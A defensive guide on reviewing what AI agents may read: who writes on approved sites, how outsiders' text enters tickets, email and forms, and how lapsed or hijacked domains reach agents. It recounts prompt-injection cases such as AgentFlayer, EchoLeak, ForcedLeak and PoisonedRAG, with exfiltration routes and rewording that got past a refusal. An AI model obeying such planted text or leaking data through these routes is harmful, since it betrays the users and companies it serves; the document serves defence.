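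For each kind of page, the reviewer should save the text that the agent receives and compare it with the page in a browser, because about 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to human visitors. One of the Gemini CLI attacks was also hidden from the project's maintainers, who saw what looked like an ordinary bug report about special characters in a key. The reviewer can then mark who wrote each part of the saved text: the operator, a seller, a customer, an advertiser or somebody else.

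The next step is to find out what a stranger has to do to post text in each of those parts. The site's sign-up rules and help pages often explain this, but the surest way to find out is to open an account and try to post something ordinary. That also shows whether a post appears at once or waits for a moderator. It also helps to check whether authors can edit their posts later, because they could then change a comment after a moderator has approved it.

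### How much moderation helps

If moderators remove hostile posts after publication, the protection depends on how quickly they do it. If a page receives r hostile posts per day and each stays up for T days, an average of r × T are live at any moment. With one post every 30 days, each removed after a day, that average is 1/30, so an agent that visits at a random time has about a 3% chance of finding one. If each post stays up for a month, the agent will usually find at least one.

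Removal is often slow, or never happens. On 10 November 2026, Nakibly and Babo found 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks still online and intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Some maintainers had closed the issue, which marks it as dealt with but leaves the text where agents can read it. On the wider web, among pages that had injections in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already had an injection in the earlier copy. Most of these injections were probably the site operators' own text, so the figure is better evidence of how long injections last than of how well sites moderate.

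The speed of moderation hardly matters when an agent reads new posts as soon as they arrive, as agents that sort issues do, because no moderator will see the posts first. Only approval before publication helps in that case, and the person who approves the posts has to look at the raw text.

### Replacing the domain with something narrower

Once the reviewer knows which pages the agent needs and who writes on them, the company can often approve only part of the domain. One option is to approve a single folder by its path, which Copilot's firewall allows. This works well when the operator keeps its own pages separate from what users write, for example with documentation in one folder and a user forum in another.

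A path reflects how a site arranges its addresses, which may have little to do with who wrote what. On GitHub, a project's issues sit below the project's address, as in OpenAI's example. A company that approves everything under that address excludes millions of other repositories but still allows the project's issues. To exclude those too, it needs a deeper path that covers only the files. A path also can't separate a product description from the reviews below it on the same page, though some tools can mask the untrusted parts. Only software that checks the full address can enforce a path.

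The other option is to give the agent a reviewed copy of the site. Someone saves the pages the agent needs, removes comments, adverts and hidden text, reads what is left and stores it where only a few employees can change it. The agent reads the copy, and the original site comes off the allowlist. This is manageable for documentation. If 15 pages of a 300-page manual change in a month, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each changed page needs two and a half hours that month. The initial review takes longer.

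Copying an approved site protects the agent only if someone reviews the copy, because a script that copies the site every night will also copy any text an attacker has added. Searching the copy for suspicious phrases is a poor substitute for reading it. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, and the search would have missed an attack worded differently. Reading the copy is also difficult, because good documentation is full of commands that readers are supposed to run. An engineer should do the review, since the reviewer has to understand what each command does.

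Some results for typical page types might look like this:

| Page type | Who writes it | What to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | The operator, sometimes with edits proposed by strangers | A reviewed copy, or the documentation folder if the operator checks every edit |
| Files in one GitHub project | The project's maintainers and people whose changes they accept | A path that covers the files and leaves out the issues |
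| GitHub issues and comments | Any account holder, on most public projects | Nothing, or only posts by people with push access |
| Forum answers and product reviews | Any registered user | Reviewed copies of the few that the agent needs |
| Job posts and marketplace listings | Employers, recruiters and sellers | The live pages, if the task is to read new listings |

No allowlist entry can make the job posts and listings safe to read. An agent that compares new vacancies has to read text from strangers who want something from it, and a copy held for review would be out of date. The company can still approve the site, but it should record that anyone willing to post a vacancy can write to the agent. It then has to protect itself by limiting what the agent can do after reading a post, for example by giving it no access to private data.

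## Checking internal documents, tickets and insiders

A company can check its own systems much more closely than someone else's website, because it can see every account and change every permission. But a list of accounts shows only who can log in, and much of the text in those systems comes from people who never log in. They fill in a form, send an email or speak on a call, and software copies their words into a place employees think of as internal.

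### How outsiders' text gets in

Internal systems are often built to take in content from outsiders. A "contact sales" form creates customer records, and email to a support address creates tickets. In other cases nobody planned for outside content to get in, as when a supplier's synced folder is added to the company's search index.

| Internal store | How an outsider's text gets in | Whose account appears on it |
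|---|---|---|
| Customer records | A public web form creates a record | Often the form's integration |
| Tickets | Software turns support emails into tickets, or copies tickets from another help desk | Often the integration |
| Shared files | A guest edits a file, or a synced folder brings in a supplier's documents | The guest, or the employee who set up the sync |
| Calendars | Someone sends an invitation with a description | The sender, who needs only an email address |
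| Meeting transcripts | A participant from outside speaks | The transcription software |
| Error logs | Someone sends an application input that makes it record an error | The application |

Error logs are the easiest of these to overlook because they look like pure machine output. SC Media describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. They planted text suggesting a fix in an error report. When the coding agent Cursor asked Sentry's own agent, Seer, to analyse the report, Seer repeated the planted fix as its own finding. Cursor accepted the analysis and ran a malicious package. The attacker's text had reached Cursor through two systems that the developer had good reason to trust.

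### From a support email to a developer's secrets

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* traces one of these routes from end to end. Snyk Labs (2025) credits the work to Marina Simakov, who published it on 1 August 2025. The attack goes through three products that many software companies use together:

1. A stranger emails a company's support address, and the help-desk program Zendesk creates a support ticket.
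2. An integration copies the ticket into Jira, where the company's developers keep track of their work.
3. A developer asks Cursor, which has a connection to Jira, to deal with the ticket.
4. Cursor reads the planted instructions and searches the code repository for a login token.
5. Cursor sends the token to the attacker's server. It could also post the token as a comment on the ticket, and if Zendesk and Jira sync in both directions, the comment may travel back to the stranger.

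Zendesk, Jira and the integration all worked as intended. The developer wrongly assumed that a ticket in the company's own Jira came from a colleague, or at least from someone a colleague had checked.

The attack did not work every time. Cursor refused the first version of the ticket, citing good security practice, but complied after Simakov reworded it. In another test, it refused several versions before one led it to login details stored outside the repository, even though a setting meant to protect outside files was on. Cursor did not send the details anywhere, because Simakov had turned off automatic running of tools for that test. Zenity says many developers leave automatic running on because approving every step is exhausting. The refusals are only mildly reassuring, since an attacker can try again by sending another email.

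Zenity told Cursor about the problem on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied three days later that this was a known issue and that users should limit their connectors to those that access "trusted content". This advice assumes that the content behind some connectors can be trusted, and leaves users to check whether that is true. Willison called the advice "pretty difficult" to follow, because attackers have so many ways to get their text in front of a model.

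The Jira case supports Willison's view. To follow Cursor's advice, the developer would have had to know that Zendesk tickets flowed into Jira, and a support manager can set up that kind of integration without engineers knowing. Cursor's other suggestion, to hide sensitive files from the agent, is easier to follow, though Zenity regards it as a best-effort measure.

An attacker may not need the link between two products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes how a team from the security company Cato Networks submitted a malicious ticket directly through Jira Service Management, where an employee's AI tools then processed it. The coding agent in the example deployment reads tickets from the same product.

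### An unread email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but researchers at Aim Labs got data out of it by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how they did it.

The employee did not have to open the email. When the employee asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine material. It then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information from the conversation and the retrieved documents into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

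The attack got past several defences, each of which relied on a false assumption. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because the instructions in it seemed to be written for a human reader. A filter that removes external links did not recognise every link format. The browser loaded images only from approved hosts, but one of them was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

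According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found further problems in May. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that follow-up analyses on 12 June found no sign of real attacks. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected.

The same team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made". All three again begin with an email that nobody opens. The data leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the dates of Microsoft's fixes as 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and adds that Copilot's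 documented block on outgoing traffic from its code sandbox failed. Cato knows of no real attacks that used these flaws.

None of these fixes changes who can write to the mailbox. Some agents are more exposed than Copilot because they start work whenever an email arrives, without waiting for an employee's question. After its own attacks on a customer-service agent, Zenity Labs warns against letting just anyone trigger an agent this way.

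### Public forms that fill internal records

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes two attacks, published by the security company Capsule in April 2026, that began with a form. The first, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. An attacker wrote instructions in an ordinary field of a SharePoint form, such as the comments field. The agent received that text joined to its own instructions, took customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists, and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the data from leaving.

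Microsoft's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a public vulnerability record, confirms that the attacker did not need to log in. Claw Times says Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, about seven weeks after Capsule reported it, but calls the patch incomplete. CSO Online's account does not include that finding, so a company that relies on the patch should test its own forms.

The other attack, PipeLeak, used a public form for sales enquiries that feeds Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. When an employee asked the agent to review the new enquiry, it collected many other customer records and emailed them to the attacker. Salesforce at first called the leak "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that makes a person approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce later told SiliconANGLE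 that it had addressed the issue (*Capsule Security launches with $7M to secure AI agents at runtime*, 2026), and Claw Times reports that approval is now on by default when an agent sends email.

That default seems a reasonable compromise, because approving outgoing emails interrupts work much less than approving every step would. Capsule was right that an optional control does little for customers who never turn it on, but the company also sells a product that monitors agents.

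*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Zenity had again used a sales enquiry to take over an Agentforce agent. This time the data left through domain-name lookups, which bypassed the link controls Salesforce had added after an earlier attack called ForcedLeak. Salesforce closed the gap on 18 August, before Zenity published.

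Attackers submitted text through the same kind of form three times in about a year, and each time Salesforce responded by restricting how data could get out. Closing the form was hardly an option, because businesses need enquiries from strangers to find new customers. As with job posts and marketplace listings, the company has to limit what the agent can do after reading an enquiry.

### Getting a planted document in front of the agent

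A form or a ticket reaches the agent because someone asks about it. In a large store of documents, a planted page must first turn up in a search. Many systems split each document into short passages and use a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does the same with the user's question and compares the two, often with this formula, where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's:

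similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The agent then receives the passages with the highest scores, say the top five. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether anyone checked it. A planted passage reaches the agent if fewer than five genuine passages score higher, so its chances depend on how many genuine passages score well, not on how many documents the company owns. This helps explain why Chang and colleagues found that the size of a collection made no observable difference. Subjects with few passages are therefore the most exposed. If a wiki has only three passages about refunds, almost any new passage about refunds will make the top five.

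An attacker who doesn't know what employees will ask can try to cover many subjects. A short email matches only a narrow range of questions, so the EchoLeak researchers wrote a long one that covered many everyday staff topics, expecting Copilot to split it into separate passages. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects, even though the researchers did not know which search model it used.

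*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether texts planted in a document collection could make a model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Each planted text had one part that matched the question and another that supported the wrong answer. With five such texts per question in collections of millions, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The texts contained false statements but no commands, so a filter that looks for instructions would have missed them.

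The models in that study are long out of date, but using a stronger model does not fix the search step. In 2026, Chang and colleagues needed only one document per question. They too separated the part of the text that gets it retrieved from the part that does the harm, which in their case could be any instruction. In one test of a complete system, a single email caused agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to leak login keys in more than 80% of attempts. Newer models may well refuse more often, but the ReLeak attacks suggest that refusal was still unreliable in autumn 2026, at least in one very widely used product.

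### When the agent can see more than the writer

Permission systems usually check whether a person may read a document, but not whether the document's author should be able to influence what that person's agent does. This gap mattered less before agents, because an employee who read a strange request in a document could ignore it.

Suppose a contractor can edit one space in the wiki but cannot open the payroll files. The finance manager can open both, and so can the manager's AI assistant. If the assistant retrieves the contractor's page while answering a question, any instructions on that page reach a program with access to payroll, even though every permission is set correctly. Ravia describes EchoLeak similarly, as an "underprivileged email" from outside that got the model to use privileged data on its behalf.

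The reviewer should compare the least trusted person who can write to a store with the most privileged agent that reads it. A wide gap is a warning sign even if everyone on the list is an employee. The company can narrow the gap by letting fewer people write to the store or by limiting what the agent can see. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, written after another Copilot flaw, recommends limiting access. It advises companies to give each account the least access it needs and to review permissions regularly. With less access, the finance manager's assistant can no longer answer a question that needs both the wiki and the payroll files, so the manager has to combine the two by hand.

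### Employees, stolen accounts and careless pasting

All the attacks above started outside the company. Even if the company closed every outside route, someone authorized to write in its systems could still plant an instruction. The right protection depends on how that person comes to do so.

A hostile employee or contractor with ordinary write access can put instructions in a page that someone else's agent reads, and so reach data that their own account cannot open. This may also hide their involvement, because the logs will record, for example, that the finance manager's agent opened the payroll files. Having a colleague review each page protects against this better than background checks do, and an edit history that nobody can alter lets an investigator trace an instruction back to its author.

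An attacker is more likely to get hold of an account that can edit the agent's sources when more employees have editing rights. The formula for chance exposure applies, with accounts in place of items. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, an invented figure, and the thefts are independent. If 400 employees can edit the pages that the agent reads, the chance that an attacker gets at least one of their accounts is about 87%. If only 20 can, it is about 10%. Two-step login reduces the risk further by making each account harder to steal. Requiring a colleague to approve each edit also helps, since the attacker would then need two accounts or a careless approver.

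Careless pasting is probably the most common of these problems, though no one seems to have measured it. Once an employee has copied a supplier's product guide into the wiki, it appears under a trusted name, and login controls don't help because the employee is authorized to post there. Manipulative text can come from ordinary companies as well as criminals. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that were written to manipulate AI assistants, for instance to bias their recommendations. An employee who pastes a vendor's page into a purchasing document could bring in something similar. A workable rule is to put outside text in an attachment or a separate area that agents cannot read. Provenance labels could record the original author, if they survive copying.

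### Checking a store before the agent reads it

Zenity recommends listing every connector and asking, for each data source behind it, whether any of its content could come from outside. The reviewer should start at the data source and work backwards. For a ticket tracker, that means listing every mailbox, form and program that can create or change a ticket, then doing the same for each of those programs until every route ends at a group of people. The Jira case would have taken two steps, from Jira to Zendesk and from Zendesk to anyone with an email address.

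Diagrams of these connections are often out of date, so the connections themselves are worth testing. The reviewer can send an ordinary message containing a unique, harmless phrase through each public form and address, wait a day, and search for the phrase with the agent's own search tool. If the phrase turns up in a store, outsiders can add text to that store. The test will miss any route that nobody thought to try, such as an error log. Tracing takes staff time but doesn't reduce what the agent can use unless the company decides to disconnect something.

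The company should next list the store's editors, including guests, the accounts that programs use, and the members of any group with write access, because a group can grow without anyone changing the store's own settings. It can then remove people who don't need to edit. This does reduce usefulness, because when 20 people can correct the wiki instead of 400, mistakes stay in it for longer and the agent will repeat them.

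Records that outsiders can add text to should go into a separate store. Agents that read this store should have no access to private data and no way to send messages out, and agents with access to private data should never search it. A single ticket can contain both a customer's email and an engineer's comments, so the whole ticket should go into the separate store unless the tracker can reliably filter by author.

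Information still has to get from one side to the other. An employee can write a new ticket in their own words, or the software can pass on only fixed fields, such as a product version chosen from a list. An automatic summary is not a safe substitute because it can repeat the attacker's suggestion, as Seer's analysis did. Rewriting 40 tickets a day at three minutes each takes a support team two hours. The agent also loses the exact wording of customers' reports, which sometimes contains the detail that explains the bug.

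The last step is to let the agent retrieve only approved versions. The search index holds the version of each page that a reviewer last accepted and leaves out later edits until someone has read them. On a wiki of 2,000 pages where 5% change each week, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each changed page needs more than eight hours a week, which few companies would keep up. If the agent uses only 200 of those pages, and they change at the same rate, the review takes 50 minutes a week.

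Approved versions lag behind the live page, which matters most in an emergency. If engineers rewrite the recovery instructions during an outage, the agent will keep recommending the old ones until a reviewer approves the new ones. Employees can still open the live page themselves, so the company should tell them when the agent's copy is out of date.

With these measures in place, the coding agent in the example deployment would read approved wiki pages and tickets that employees had written. Customers' emails would go to another agent with no access to the code. The coding agent could still receive an attacker's instructions if a reviewer approved a bad page, or if an employee rewriting a ticket copied over a line they didn't understand.

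## Checking that approved domains stay in the right hands

A company approves a domain because of who controls it at the time, but the allowlist records only the address. If someone else takes over the domain, the agent keeps reading from it and sending data to it as before. A reviewer's findings about who can write on the site hold only while the same people control it.

The holder of a domain pays a registrar, a company that sells domain registrations, for a fixed period and then has to renew. The holder also sets records in the Domain Name System (DNS) that tell computers which server to contact for each name. An outsider can take control by registering a domain that its holder failed to renew, by changing the DNS records, or by taking over the server.

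### ForcedLeak and the five-dollar domain

*ForcedLeak* (Noma Security, 2025) describes how the company's researchers got sales records out of Salesforce's Agentforce through a domain that Salesforce had approved. Like the later PipeLeak, the attack began with a public form for sales enquiries. Most of the form's fields were too short to hold useful instructions, but the description field accepted 42,000 characters, so the researchers planted their instructions there. When an employee asked the agent to look at the enquiry and answer its questions, the agent also followed those instructions. It looked up the email addresses of other sales contacts and put them in the web address of an image, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

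Salesforce had a defence against this kind of leak. Its pages carried a content security policy that let an employee's browser load images only from listed hosts. But one listed domain, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. They set up a server there to record incoming requests. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to that server.

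A sending restriction depends on two premises, that data goes only to listed destinations and that no attacker can read it there. The first held throughout, because the browser enforced the list as written. The second presumably held while Salesforce controlled the domain, and stopped holding once anyone could buy it. Testing whether the browser enforced the list would therefore not have exposed the problem. Nothing had ever protected what the agent read, since anyone could fill in the form.

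Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained the domain and, by 8 September, had begun enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents' output, according to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). Noma published its report on 25 September.

Noma says that theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the content security policy. That is fair, but the lapsed domain may not have been the only way past it. The same policy allowed every address under amazonaws.com, where any customer of Amazon's cloud can run a server. Regaining the lapsed domain fixed only that entry, so someone still has to check whether the others should be allowed.

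The new list needs the same upkeep as the old one. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that this newer agent removes web addresses from its output until an administrator approves them. That is a sensible default, but the instructions use docs.google.com as the example entry, and in the Superhuman case an attacker could collect a user's emails through that host.

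### Other ways an address changes hands

A domain can change hands without lapsing. Polyfill.io supplied code that helped older browsers display modern websites, and many sites loaded that code directly from it. cside's *The Polyfill.io web supply chain attack* reports that a company called Funnull bought the domain in February 2024, and that by June the code was redirecting phone users to scam and betting sites. The sites' operators had approved the domain's address, which stayed the same after the sale. cside, a security company, counted more than 490,000 affected websites, and attributes the widely quoted figure of 100,000 to a search tool that stopped counting there.

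A stranger can also take over a subdomain while the owner keeps the main domain. Suppose a company points analytics.example.com at a storage account it rents from a cloud provider, then closes the account but forgets to delete the DNS record. On some cloud services, a stranger can open a new account under the old name and control what appears at the company's address. Security researchers call the leftover record a dangling DNS record.

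*Dangling DNS* (Bachu, 2026) describes how an agent might follow instructions on a subdomain taken over in this way. The scenario is hypothetical and comes from a vendor's blog post, but it is plausible because a company's own domain is among the first things an administrator would approve. An entry that covers all of the domain's subdomains would include any that the company has forgotten.

An intruder may instead break into the account the owner uses to manage the domain. *Domijn* (2026), an empirical study of registrars and their resellers, found that improper two-factor authentication was a key weakness in protecting these accounts. The marketing-analytics company AppsFlyer had an incident at its registrar in March 2026. According to AppsFlyer's *March 10th, 2026 Incident* (2026), traffic for one of its subdomains went to attackers' servers from about 00:31 to 09:47 UTC. Some visitors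 to websites that used AppsFlyer's code received a modified version of that code.

Polyfill.io and AppsFlyer both supplied code to other people's websites, so an attacker could reach those sites' visitors without taking over the sites' own domains. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) examines this risk for agents that use WebMCP, a standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. In its threat model, the attacker controls an advertising or analytics script on an honest site. Browsers treat that script as part of the site, so it can offer the agent malicious tools and try to withdraw the genuine ones.

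A proxy blocks such a script only if the browser fetches it from an unlisted domain. It won't block the script if the site serves it from its own domain, or if an administrator has approved the supplier's domain because pages broke without it. A tool that fetches a page's text without running its scripts avoids most of this risk, but it fails on sites that need scripts to show their content.

### How common lapsed and exposed addresses are

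Training datasets for AI models can have the same weakness as an allowlist, because the domains they list can change hands. Developers often distribute large image collections as lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the images from whoever controls those addresses at the time. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked ten such lists for expired domains. Older lists generally had a higher share of images on expired domains. The share was about 6.5% in a collection from 2010, compared with 0.3% and 1.5% in two from 2022.

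For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in either the LAION-400M or the COYO-700M collection, a share that earlier research suggested was enough to plant errors in a model. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

Carlini and colleagues also bought several lapsed domains from each list and recorded the requests they received. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, and they found no evidence that anyone had actually carried out the attack. The requests show that software working from an old list keeps contacting the same address after the domain lapses.

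A more recent study, *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026), measures how different kinds of upkeep affect the problem. It examines systems that verify who controls a domain and then grant that person something, such as the right to publish software under a matching name. It counts the resulting links that stayed valid after the domain's registration ended.

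| System | When it checks who controls the domain | Links that outlived the registration |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Name Service, older method (links domains to cryptocurrency wallets) | Once | 24% |
| Maven Central (distributes Java software) | Once | 15% |
| Website security certificates, for newly registered domains | At issue, with an expiry date | About 3% |
| Ethereum Name Service, newer method | On every use | None, by design |

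An allowlist without expiry dates works like the systems that check only once. The percentages don't apply directly to a list of well-known documentation sites, which should lapse far less often than cryptocurrency names. A stale link also doesn't mean that an attacker has used it. But the difference between the systems is large, and expiry dates should help with any list.

Dangling subdomains are a problem even for rich organisations. Silent Push's *Danglegeddon* (2026) examined about 12,500 domains, including those of government bodies and Fortune 500 companies, and found 16,000 dangling subdomains. The researchers automated the takeover of 4,000 of them. The cloud provider's safeguards protected about 5,000 others. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to help write their scripts and had a working takeover tool within hours.

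That is about one takeover for every three domains, but it doesn't mean a third of the domains were vulnerable, because some organisations had far more dangling records than others. One carmaker had 1,437 on a single domain. Silent Push also sells a service that finds such records. Still, SecurityWeek's *DangleGeddon* names Ford, Eli Lilly and Société Générale among the organisations involved, so a famous name is poor evidence that an organisation controls all its subdomains.

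Criminals already use the technique. APNIC's *Abuse of dangling DNS records on cloud platforms* (2024) reports 20,904 hijacks, all used to host malicious content, across 12 cloud platforms between 2020 and 2023. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a more recent campaign in which attackers used abandoned university subdomains for fake security checks, malicious downloads and tech support scams.

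### When a few minutes of control are enough

An attacker who knows when a system will read a page doesn't need to control it for long. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with Wikipedia, where editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Many AI developers train on official copies of the encyclopedia. Wikipedia made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour.

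An attacker could therefore make a harmful edit just before the copy. Editors might soon remove it from the live page, but it would stay in the copy permanently. The researchers estimated from the timing of past edits and reversals that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits and expected limits on editing and bans on offending accounts to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

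The same weakness can affect an agent that checks an approved page at nine every morning, or a script that copies a documentation site every night at midnight. Reading at random times makes the attack harder to plan. Holding each copy for a day before the agent can use it helps more, provided that someone applies the site's corrections to the copy before releasing it. The researchers estimate that on Wikipedia, extending the waiting period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The drawback is that the agent always works from a day-old page.

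### Keeping each entry up to date

Every entry needs an owner (a named employee responsible for it) and an expiry date, after which the proxy refuses the domain unless the owner renews the entry. The owner should record who operates the site, why the agent needs it, when the current domain registration began and ends, and which name servers (the machines that hold its DNS records) it uses. Later reviewers need this record to compare with the site's current details.

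Expiry dates cause interruptions when owners forget to renew their entries, so the company will want reminders and a quick way to restore an entry. Keeping an entry until somebody objects is more convenient, but nobody may notice when its owner leaves. Silent Push attributes many of the orphaned records it found to staff turnover, layoffs and mergers.

A small program can check registrations and DNS records every day. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues put the time between expiry and deletion at about 80 days for domains with common endings such as .com, so a company that watches expiry dates will usually have some weeks to remove a domain from its allowlist before a stranger can register it. Most of the lapses they studied came just after an anniversary of the registration, especially the first, so those are also good dates for a manual check.

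If the registration date changes, the program should suspend the entry at once and alert the entry's owner. For websites that load outside code, *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes a similar rule that blocks requests to recently registered domains. It notes that no standard mechanism warns administrators about expiring domains and a lapse can go unnoticed for months. In one case it cites, criminals re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014 and used it to steal card details from more than 40 online shops.

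The company can prevent dangling records on its own domains. Silent Push recommends deleting the DNS record before closing the cloud account behind it, and choosing providers that make customers prove they own a domain before using it. It also advises watching the public logs of newly issued website certificates, since someone who takes over a subdomain can usually obtain a valid certificate for it. A certificate that nobody at the company requested is a strong warning sign. The logs are less useful for other people's sites, because the company can't tell an intruder's certificate from a routine renewal.

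The owner should also remove entries that the agent no longer uses. If each of the seventy or so domains on OpenAI's preset list had a hypothetical 1% chance of changing hands in a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^70, or about 50%. With 20 entries, it would be about 18%. The owner can use proxy logs to find domains that the agent has not contacted for, say, 90 days, and can restore one in a few minutes if it is needed. Removing the lapsed domain in ForcedLeak should not have disrupted anything for Salesforce, since its own content could no longer load from there.

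Some changes of control appear in the news before they appear in any technical record. News of a merger, sale, bankruptcy or planned closure should send the entry back for approval as if it were new. The entry's owner should then find out who will run the site and whether the rules on who can write there will change. This could have helped with polyfill.io. SecurityWeek reported that the domain's change of owner in February 2024 had raised fears of the kind of attack that followed, so careful administrators had about four months to stop using the domain.

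The work is modest for a short list. If an owner spends ten minutes on each entry twice a year, seventy entries take about 23 hours a year and twenty take less than seven hours. The daily checks are automated, but someone has to handle the false alarms that occur when an honest operator moves to a new hosting company.

### What monitoring misses

Registration and DNS checks work well against a lapsed domain and badly against most other changes of control.

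| How control changes | Registration date | DNS records |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger registers a lapsed domain | Changes | Usually change |
| An intruder gets into the registrar account | Usually stays the same | Usually change |
| A stranger claims an abandoned cloud resource | Stays the same | Stay the same, though the address may stop working for a while first |
| The owner sells the domain or the whole company | Usually stays the same | May stay the same |
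| An intruder hacks the site or one of its script suppliers | Stays the same | Stay the same for the approved site |

Domain sales are hard to detect because the new owner can take over the existing registration. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues could not detect such transfers in their study because registrars now hide most owners' names for privacy. Some national registries, such as Germany's .de, also omit registration dates, so even a lapsed registration may appear only as a gap in the DNS records.

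Short hijacks can also fall between checks. AppsFlyer's lasted a little over nine hours. A weekly check at a random time would have had about a 6% chance of falling within that period, and a daily check about 39%. Checking the DNS records before every request would do better, but a legitimate site may change its server addresses often, and the proxy would need a way to tell whether each change was harmless.

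A hacked site is the most serious gap in these checks because only its content changes. The domain has the same owner, the DNS records lead to the same server, and the certificate is valid, but an intruder now writes the pages.

The company could record a cryptographic hash of each approved page, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and block any page whose hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues recommended this for training data, then measured how much data it would exclude. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often because sites had resized or compressed them. Live web pages change far more often than stored images, so the agent would soon lose access to most of them.

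Hashes are practical for a reviewed copy because it should change only when a reviewer accepts a new version. If someone hacks the original site, their changes cannot reach an agent that reads the copy unless a reviewer approves them. An approved site may start serving malicious content without warning, so a company that lets the agent read live pages has to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

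When the company learns that an approved site has changed hands or been hacked, it should remove the site from the allowlist. Its staff should then work out the last date on which they can show that the site was in the right hands, and go through the agent's tool records for everything it has read there or sent there since. The company therefore needs to keep those records for at least as long as the interval between its manual checks.

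## Checking repositories and software dependencies

A company that approves npm or GitHub lets in work by people it has never heard of. A coding agent reads this work and also runs much of it. An allowlist entry for a registry or repository therefore needs checks on both what the code does and what its text could get an agent to do. Most of the usual defences help only with checking the code.

### Packages that bring in other packages

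Suppose a developer asks the agent to add ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript code. ESLint relies on other packages, including flat-cache and file-entry-cache, and those rely on more. The package manager, the program that installs packages, finds and downloads them all. The company then depends on everyone who can publish any of these packages, even though the developer asked only for ESLint.

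Any of those packages could traditionally run code on the machine during installation, through a command called an install script. GitHub, which runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reports. Version 12 of npm's package manager turns them off unless the project allows them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), this also stops packages from compiling code during installation, so some will not work until someone approves their scripts. A malicious package is still unsafe to use, because its code can run when the agent starts the program or its tests.

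The agent also reads text written by package authors, such as README files, code comments and error messages. Error messages are a particular worry because an agent that fixes bugs spends much of its time reading them and trying what they suggest. A legitimate error message may recommend running a command, so a malicious message that does the same may not look suspicious.

### Files that configure the agent

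Some files in a repository are there specifically for agents. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a cloud session of Claude Code takes standing instructions from the CLAUDE.md file in its copy of the repository. It also takes tool server settings from that copy, as well as hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments.

Instruction files and hooks are more dangerous than a README. A hostile README works only if the model treats its text as more than data, whereas the model is supposed to follow an instruction file. The surrounding program runs a hook's command regardless of the model's output.

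Attackers took over the account behind keyv, a popular JavaScript package for storing data, and in August 2026 they planted hooks in its repository. The hooks would start malware when a developer or coding agent opened a copy of the repository, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Nobody had to install a package, so turning off install scripts would not have helped. An allowlist containing github.com would have let the files through.

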